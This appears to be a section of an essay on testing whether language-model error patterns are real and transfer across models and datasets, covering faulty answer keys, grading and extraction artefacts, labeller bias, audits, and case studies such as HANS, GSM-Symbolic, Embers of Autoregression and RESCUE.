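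Some failures shared by every model are genuine. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two were grading faults, such as a marker rejecting "1, 2, and 4" because the answer key had "1, 2, 4". In the other four, the models shared a habit. On one question, for example, they all gave an energy per mole when the key had it per gram.

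### How a faulty key becomes a pattern

RM-Bench, the source of most of Land and Bikel's 27 items, shows how an answer key can produce a plausible error pattern. The benchmark tests whether a model prefers style to substance when it judges replies. Its hard items pair a short, plain version of the better reply with a long, formatted version of the worse one. A researcher who read the failures would conclude that models favour long replies, and would find the same pattern in other models.

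The shorter reply, which the answer key marked as better, was often too short to be useful. When the user asked how to make escargot, the reply marked better summarised the recipe in one sentence, while the one marked worse gave the ingredients, measurements and oven temperature. Judging by the models' answers, 32% of the hard chat items may be mislabelled. Models may well be biased towards longer replies, but items like these can't show whether they are.

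Faulty keys can also pass from one dataset to another. One MMLU-Pro question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its path. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the key has 198.7. JudgeBench, a test of models as judges, reused the question and its key. To be marked correct, a judge must prefer a reply that says 198.7 to one that says 202.7, although both are wrong. Land and Bikel reviewed six suspect items in JudgeBench's knowledge section, and all six came from MMLU-Pro. Anyone who found a pattern in MMLU-Pro and confirmed it in JudgeBench could be counting the same mistakes twice.

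### What remains after cleaning

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen well-known benchmarks and called the results platinum benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key where that was the only fault, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The table shows the average number of errors per model on five of the benchmarks.

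| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | – | – | 5% |

Across the fourteen benchmarks that allowed this comparison, the share ranged from 0% to 93%. Removing questions lowers the error count even if they are sound, but this explains only part of the fall. The cleaning removed 9% of the questions in SVAMP and 77% of the errors.

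Removing the false errors revealed two patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes rounded a whole-number answer up by one, including 20% of the time when the correct answer was prime. Vendrow and colleagues confirmed both patterns on newly generated questions. Neither pattern appeared in every model, and other models answered the questions about events without difficulty. A failure confined to some models is harder to blame on the answer key, because a wrong key would normally mark every model that answered correctly as wrong.

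In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. After the review, very few of the errors were the model's own.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
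| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 4.8% of the apparent failures were the model's own errors. The rest came mainly from faulty questions or answer keys on HLE-Physics, and mainly from graders' mistakes on PHYBench. A claim such as "the model fails advanced physics questions" would have held on all four datasets, mostly for reasons unrelated to physics.

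### Answer formats, extraction and token limits

A benchmark score depends on several steps between the question and the mark, and each can produce a false pattern.

- The prompt template asks for an answer in a certain form. If it is vague, models from one developer may all choose a form that the grader can't read, which looks like a family weakness.
- The token limit cuts off long replies. Problems with many steps need longer replies, so the model appears to fail at multi-step reasoning.
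- The extractor searches the reply for the final answer. If it takes the last number, then "12 apples, enough for 3 days" becomes 3, and the model appears to confuse two quantities.
- The comparison with the key may reject an equivalent answer. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$, and the grader awarded no marks because the key had $\sqrt6P/18$, which is the same quantity.

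*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the grader can matter. The paper scored several multi-agent systems on MATH, a set of competition problems, using the same underlying model and five grading methods. One system, AgentVerse, scored 79.0% when a language model extracted and compared the answers, but 25.6% under a set of fixed rules. The two graders based on language models agreed with human checks more than 98% of the time, compared with 27% to 66% for the three rule-based graders.

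They also sorted AgentVerse's failures when it ran on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B. AgentVerse first asks the model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format, and if the model gets the format wrong, the system may never produce an answer. Such format errors made up about 22% of the failures on GPQA-Diamond, 53% on MMLU-Pro and 57% on MATH. (The published shares for GPQA-Diamond add up to 102%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

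Format errors are real failures for anyone using the system, but they distort claims about reasoning. Suppose that 30% of the wrong answers on both GPQA-Diamond and MATH come from misreading the question. With format errors included, misreading would account for about 23% of all failures on GPQA-Diamond and 13% on MATH. Misreading would seem much rarer on MATH, although the only difference is how often the system produced an answer.

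Cutting a model off early can have a similar effect. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, a 2026 study of when to stop a model's reasoning, repeatedly asked a small model for its current answer while it worked on MATH problems with a limit of 3,072 tokens. Two people labelled the 134 cases in which these requests gave the same wrong answer. The model had settled on a wrong value in 24.6% of them and had not yet reached a conclusion in 56.7%. In the other 18.7%, the format of the request caused the wrong answer.

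A researcher can avoid some of this confusion by recording why each attempt failed before looking for patterns. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) separates wrong answers from refusals, replies that reached the token limit, and faults in the testing software. Only the wrong answers should count towards a claim about reasoning, but the report should still include the number of other failures.

### One labeller for both datasets

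Even with a sound answer key and grader, a person or model still has to categorize each mistake. If the same language model categorizes mistakes in both the source and target data, as in ErrorMap, its biases can make their error patterns look alike.

Suppose a labeller correctly identifies 80% of the failures caused by misreading, but also applies that label to 20% of the other failures. If the true share of misreadings is $s$, the labeller will report

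$$0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.$$

If misreading causes 30% of the failures on the source dataset and 5% on the target, the labeller reports 38% and 23%. Misreading has become six times rarer as a cause of failure, but the reported figures suggest that most of the pattern transferred. If misreading disappeared, the labeller would still report 20%.

Both labellers need to label both datasets, because using a different labeller for each would bring back the problem seen in *MAESTRO*, where the judges disagreed. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), models from three providers checked whether the labels in a set of human preferences were wrong. Each pair of models agreed on 60% to 68% of the cases, and all three agreed on 48%. They differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

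### Checking the measurement

The researcher should make these checks on the source and target data before scoring the pattern, and keep every correction even if it weakens the result.

**Auditing the questions that all or most models fail helps find faulty answer keys.** Checking only the questions that every model fails often misses too many. In the invented negation benchmark, 50 of the 1,000 questions have a faulty key. If six models each err independently on 10% of questions, the grader will mark all six wrong on about 27 of those 50 and on almost none of the other 950. Auditing every question that at least four models fail would find about 49 of the 50, along with roughly one sound question. Real models' errors are correlated, so the audit would include more sound questions.

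The audit also has to include some answers that the grader accepted. In the negation benchmark, the faulty key led the grader to mark five of the older model's wrong answers right. If the researcher corrects only the recorded failures, the model's measured error rate on negated questions falls from 30% to 7.5%, below the true rate of 10%.

The order in which models fail can help to choose what to audit. For each question, Land and Bikel compared two curves, one in which the ablest models always match the key and one in which they never do. Their score is

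$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{never}} - \ell_{\text{always}},$$

where each $\ell$ measures how well that curve fits the models' answers. A positive score means that abler models tend to disagree with the key. Of the 874 items with a positive score, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, according to GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for each side.

This method can mistake a real weakness of strong models for a faulty key. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, where two experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the benchmark. Weaker models seemed to guess on these questions, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. Deleting every flagged question could therefore remove the error pattern being tested. The method also needs many models. Among its 100 most suspicious items, the share of true mislabels fell from 98% with 114 models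 to 71% with seven.

Audits mainly require expert time, and experts disagree. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, two reviewers gave different verdicts on 56 of 196 questions (29%), and a third had to decide. The reviewers saw an AI-written assessment first, which may have influenced them. An audit that checks only questions where models' answers differ from the key also misses any faulty question where every model gives the key's answer, for example because they all learned the published answer.

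**Regrading with a different method can reveal grading errors.** If a program marked the answers, a person or a language model can mark a sample again. This takes little work for short answers but a lot for long proofs. The two methods have to be independent, since *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found some errors that affected both the program that generated the reference answers and the one that replayed them. Regrading against the same answer key also can't reveal mistakes in the key.

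To test whether the prompt or the token limit causes an error pattern, the researcher varies both. They choose several prompt templates in advance, run each on questions inside and outside the pattern, and compare the gap in error rates between the two groups across templates. If the gap disappears with a higher token limit, the original limit probably caused it.

The researcher also has to confirm that the changes reached the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test of benchmark validity whose format changes had no effect on the prompts that the final scoring program built for two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, so the results on both would have looked perfectly stable.

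**Hiding the model and dataset from labellers** prevents them from finding a mistake because they expect it from a particular model. It takes little effort, but the style of a reply or question can still reveal its origin. Hiding too much can also make some categories impossible to apply. For *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models labelled 150 failed runs without seeing certain technical flags or which model had produced each run. Two of the seven categories depended on those flags, and the labellers never chose either, although the original rules had assigned them to 45 of the runs. Mixing in successful replies, with the marks hidden, also shows how often a labeller finds a mistake where there is none.

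**A second labeller** should apply the same written definitions as the first to both the source and target data. The researcher can then report the gap under each labeller and how often the two agree. This doubles the labelling work, and agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found 159 items on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistent but wrong. In 77.7% of all cases where a judge was consistent but wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to all three variants of the item, so rewording the question would not have revealed the mistake. A person should therefore label a random sample from both datasets, including cases on which the models agree.

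## What a successful or failed transfer shows about the cause

Suppose the negation pattern has held in every check so far. Unrelated models still fail negated questions more often than other questions, even with a corrected answer key, several prompts, and datasets by different writers. Negation then identifies questions that models are more likely to get wrong, far beyond the benchmark where a researcher first noticed the pattern.

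If models make more errors on negated questions in a new dataset too, that doesn't show that negation causes the errors. Negated questions may also be longer, contain rarer words or need an extra reasoning step, and writers may save negation for their harder questions. If length is the real cause, a developer who trains the next model on thousands of short negated questions will have wasted the effort. Testing more datasets won't necessarily identify the cause, because if negated questions are longer in all of them, the pattern will hold whether negation or length is responsible.

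### Why a pattern may fail to transfer

A failed transfer has even more possible explanations, and in several of them the original pattern was real.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern was an artefact | Correct the suspected fault in the source data and rerun the source model | The gap disappears there too |
| The target data never trigger it | Count the flagged questions, then insert the feature into some target questions | There are few flagged questions, and the gap appears after the insertion |
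| The target model makes too few errors | Write harder questions, with and without the feature | The gap appears on the harder questions |
| The prompt differs | Run both prompts on both datasets | The gap depends on the prompt |
| Training has removed the weakness | Give the older and newer versions the same newly written questions | The older version shows the gap and the newer one doesn't, even on hard questions |

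A test in which a model makes no errors cannot show that an effect is absent. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) measured how much reasoning helps six models count letters. Pooled accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a lot of it, but two Claude models gave 500 correct answers out of 500 in both settings. The study rightly reports these two as untestable. Zero errors in 500 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, so one setting could still be several times as error-prone as the other.

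### Changing one feature at a time

To find the cause, a researcher can write pairs of questions that differ only in the suspected feature. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model fails only the version with the feature, and $c$ the number in which it fails only the version without it. Over $n$ pairs, the feature changes the error rate by

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

If the feature has no effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and McNemar's test statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, should exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose that in 200 pairs the model fails only the negated version 40 times ($b$) and only the plain version 12 times ($c$). Negation then adds 14 percentage points to the error rate, and the statistic is $28^2/52 \approx 15$, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

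Researchers often start from questions the model got right and add the feature to them. Some of those answers were right by luck, so researchers should also rerun the original questions. They should also try a neutral change of similar length, because any edit may affect the model's answers.

### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used controlled sentences to test their suspicion that language-inference models trained on MultiNLI relied on three heuristics to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

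| Heuristic | Assumption | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

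MultiNLI's training data had 2,158 examples that supported the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it, which gave reason to suspect that models would learn the heuristic. A model that relied on overlap would be right on 89% of these examples, so a test set from the same source would hardly reveal the problem.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set, HANS, from templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of its 30,000 sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models were nearly always correct on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. General difficulty can't explain this gap, since crowd workers scored 75% and 77% on the two halves.

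HANS gives less clear evidence of which heuristic a model uses. The hypothesis takes all its words from the premise in every pair, so a model could fail all three groups through lexical overlap alone. One of the four models tested ignored word order, so it can't have used a heuristic that depends on word order.

To test what caused the failures, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained the same models. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that the one that ignores word order still failed where order mattered. Because the architectures had not changed, the training data must have caused much of the original failure. BERT, the newest of the four models, also improved on a separate dataset of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Its improvement was large on short sentences and modest on long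 ones.

A further experiment left some sentence types out of the added training examples. The additions included many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail it, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment", which is another bad heuristic. Anyone who retested only the old failures would have concluded that training had removed the weakness.

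Results from later models are also hard to interpret, because these models differ from earlier ones in several ways at once. Even before retraining, BERT did better than the older models on some overlap cases. It scored 39% when the premise joined two people with "and", but still 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. BERT had also learned from far more text, so McCoy and colleagues could not say whether its design or its data had helped. Present-day models differ from those of 2019 in size, data and training method. Many also do not learn inference from MultiNLI, so the explanation does not apply to them, and a perfect score from one of them would not refute it.

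### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Changing the numbers affected average accuracy more than changing the names, which had little effect. Accuracy also fell as the problems gained clauses that required further calculation.

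Accuracy fell most, by up to 65%, when a problem included a clause that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem did not generally help. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

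Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used the study as a case study while arguing that many evaluations lack statistical rigour. The spread between versions is one place where a simple calculation helps. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the generated problems into 50 sets of 100, one version of each problem per set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

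$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 4 \text{ points}.$$

The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 18 points. The expected gap is smaller if some problems are much harder than others. But random errors on a fifth of the problems would produce gaps of 12 to 15 points, even without any special sensitivity to names or numbers.

The drop from the original problems to the altered ones is better evidence, though not as strong as the number of models suggests. In 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was on the high side of the scores on the 50 altered sets. A sign test would put the probability of 21 or more by chance at about 1 in 2,000, but all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, every model's score would drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this less likely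 by keeping the new numbers close to the original ranges and checking that models could still do the arithmetic. They suspected that some models had seen the original problems in training. Even in 2024, the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

A drop in accuracy on problems that require more calculations is also weak evidence about how a model reasons. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will solve 89% of four-step problems and 78% of eight-step problems, even though it reasons the same way on both. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, but also noted that an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

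Chance can't explain the largest drops in accuracy from irrelevant clauses, but such a clause makes the problem longer, adds a number and suggests a calculation, and any of these could be the cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math Reasoning* (2026) separated these effects by using a filler clause with the same digits in a context that suggested no calculation. This filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 points when they wrote out their reasoning. A clause that did suggest a calculation lowered accuracy about 1.5 times as much when models answered directly and twice as much when they wrote out their reasoning. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. The extra number therefore accounted for half to two thirds of the drop, and the clause's apparent meaning accounted for the rest.

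*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post about retesting the 2024 paper's claims on 2026 models, points out that the paper is still commonly cited. But the distraction effect now seems to vary a great deal between models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context had some effect, but only GPT-4o-mini collapsed under it. Irrelevant clauses can therefore still mislead a language model, but we can no longer say that language models in general fail when a problem contains one.

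### A pattern predicted before testing

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text, and derives three predictions about tasks in which probability should be irrelevant. Researchers usually work in the opposite order, seeing the failures first and then looking for an explanation.

- Models will do worse on rare tasks than on common tasks of equal complexity.
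- Models will do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text.
- Models will sometimes do worse when the input is unlikely text, but this effect will be weaker.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

Suppose a model is decoding a message in a simple cipher. Judging by the letters alone, the correct sentence is 100 times as likely as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. Together, these make the wrong sentence 10 times as likely as the correct one. A perfect decoder would rule out the wrong sentence from the letters, so how common it is would not matter. This bias towards common sentences should therefore appear wherever a model is slightly unsure.

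McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. It reversed 97% of word lists when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was unlikely. It translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare variant. As predicted, the probability of the input mattered less than that of the output. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding messages was 21% for likely inputs and 11% for unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect.

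The comparisons came close to changing only one feature. To make a sentence less likely, the researchers replaced some words with unexpected ones of the same length. For the least likely sentences they also shuffled the words, which made the text ungrammatical, so the middle group, with replaced but unshuffled words, gives the cleaner test. The researchers confirmed that both models could spell nearly all of 1,000 words, to rule out difficulty handling letters as the cause.

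The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and the results again supported the predictions. By then, the pattern had appeared in several tasks and in models from four developers.

OpenAI's o1, a model trained specifically to reason, was a harder test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 did much better than earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

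At first, the effect of task frequency seemed to have disappeared in o1. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% on the common version, which uses the first letter of each word, and 99.9% on the rare version, which uses the second. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the messages were less likely, it decoded the common cipher, which shifts letters by 13 places, more accurately than a rare one that shifts them by 12. It also used far more tokens on the rare version of the acronym task, despite the nearly equal scores. Without the harder tests, one of the three predictions would have looked like a failed transfer.

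Newer work supports the role of frequency but suggests that its effect also depends on model size, grammatical construction and test method. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) comes closest to testing the cause directly, because it inserted new tasks into a model's training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, which suggests that weakness on a given rare task may disappear as models grow. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether rare words make it harder for models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Rare words lowered accuracy on only some grammatical constructions, and the effect varied with the test method. For one construction, accuracy with the rarest words rose by 2.6 points when the study measured it from the models' probabilities, but fell by 12.4 points when models had to answer yes or no.

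A topic's familiarity is a poor proxy for an answer's probability. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models judged the effects of policies, and the number of citations of the underlying research did not predict the models' accuracy. They were right only 39% of the time about fines for parents who collect children late from daycare, the subject of one of the best-known experiments in behavioural economics. This result counts against the claim that models do better on famous findings. It is weaker evidence about the original predictions, because a famous finding can still have a surprising answer.

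### Is a prediction stronger evidence than a search?

Before any transfer test, a pattern predicted in advance is less likely to fit by luck than one found by searching. Someone who searches 100 possible patterns will find a few that fit by luck, while someone who derives three predictions has only three chances to be lucky. A proper transfer test removes most of this difference. Once a researcher has fixed a single pattern and tests it on new models and data, a fluke found by searching is no more likely to pass than a fluke that was predicted.

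A theory of the cause still gives a reason to expect the pattern in untested cases, and some idea of where it should not appear. *Embers of Autoregression* implies that the effect should occur in any model that learned mainly from next-word prediction, and should shrink as the model becomes more certain of the answer. A cluster of failed questions doesn't support predictions like these. HANS does, because counts from the training data indicated which sentences would cause errors and which change to the data might help.

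Predicting a result in advance doesn't make the explanation correct, because other theories may predict the same result. People also find it easier to reverse a list of words when the result is a familiar kind of sentence, but this isn't evidence that they learned language by predicting Internet text. The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, so the experiments can't show how often probability causes errors in everyday use.

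The o1 study was a less risky test of the theory than it might appear, because McCoy and colleagues said beforehand that reasoning training might reduce the effects and that next-word prediction might preserve them. If the effects had vanished, they could have attributed that to the new training. A stricter test would be to predict how much the effects should shrink for a given amount of reasoning training, or to vary how often a task appears in training, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* did. I therefore think the controlled training experiment is much stronger evidence about the cause than the o1 prediction, though the prediction is somewhat stronger evidence about untested models.

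### Disabling the components behind an error

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of components inside a model whose removal corrects a recurring mistake. They chose five error patterns for Qwen3-8B and, separately, five for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each pattern, they had another model write 100 problems with the same mathematical structure, such as finding an average after dropping the lowest score.

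The search has four steps.

1. Collect wrong answers and have another model correct them with as few changes as possible.
2. Learn which components to switch off so that the corrected answers become more likely, while answers that were already right stay right.
3. Let the partly disabled model write its own answers, and adjust the selection according to how good they are.
4. Switch components back on if the repair works without disabling them.

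The final selections contained less than 1% of the candidate components. Liu and colleagues then rewrote all the problems and disabled the same components without searching again. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over five patterns.

| Model | Original wording, before and after | New wording, before and after | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% → 89.0% | 9.8% → 24.8% | 17% |
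| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% → 94.2% | 28.6% → 74.8% | 62% |

Accuracy on the new wording rose for all ten patterns, by an average of 15.0 points for Qwen and 46.2 for Llama. The components therefore do more than respond to one exact phrasing, although most of the repair for Qwen did depend on the wording.

Some of the original gain may also come from fitting particular problems, since the scores cover all 100 problems in each set, including the 80 used for training. The rewritten problems keep the same names, numbers and answers, so a selection that favours those answers could still help. Problems with new numbers would test this.

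Liu and colleagues tested whether disabling almost any components would have worked, using the original wording and two patterns per model. They started from randomly chosen sets of the same size and applied the same optimisation. Average accuracy was between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the components that RESCUE had found. This is good evidence that the choice of components matters, though the same control on the new wording would also have been useful.

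Searching for new components on the rewritten problems worked much better than reusing the old ones, reaching 95% on two Qwen patterns where the old components had reached 42% and 25%. Different wordings may lead the model to the same mistake through different internal mechanisms. Or several sets of components may each correct the mistake, in which case no single set is the cause. Comparing the old and new sets component by component, and disabling each set on the wording used to find the other, would help decide between these explanations.

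Rephrasing is also a much smaller change than a new dataset, because it keeps the underlying calculation and everything else that the problem generator built into the set. On ordinary GSM8K problems, disabling the components left accuracy almost unchanged, at 80% to 82% for Qwen (80% before) and 73% to 75% for Llama (73% before). That could mean these mistakes are rare in GSM8K, or that the components matter mainly for the constructed problems. To find out, a researcher could collect naturally written problems with the same structure from another source and disable the components for that error pattern, then separately disable those for a different pattern as a control.

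### Failures of a single model

RESCUE used different patterns for the two models, so it can't show that any of them is common to both. But a mistake that one model makes on nearly every problem of a certain kind is still a serious fault in that model. A hospital that uses only that model is exposed to the fault even if no other model has it.

An error pattern found in only one model is harder to blame on a faulty answer key, and it can help researchers repair that model before they have a general theory of its errors. Liu and colleagues raised Qwen's GSM8K accuracy from 80% to 91% by retraining only the components linked to a mixture of its errors. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same errors raised it to 88%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the right components. Both methods, however, started from the failures of one model.

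An error pattern specific to one model can disappear with the next release, and it reveals less about how language models work in general. These are fair reasons not to spend much time on such patterns, and they also limit what a researcher can claim. GPT-4o-mini's sharp drop in performance when given irrelevant context is evidence about that model, and perhaps about models trained in a similar way, but not about whether language models in general can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

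A claim about one model still has to hold on new questions, new datasets and reasonable changes of prompt, because the model's users will supply all three. The claim also has to specify the model version. McCoy and colleagues noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed word lists much better in its chat interface than through the API they had tested, although both were called GPT-4.
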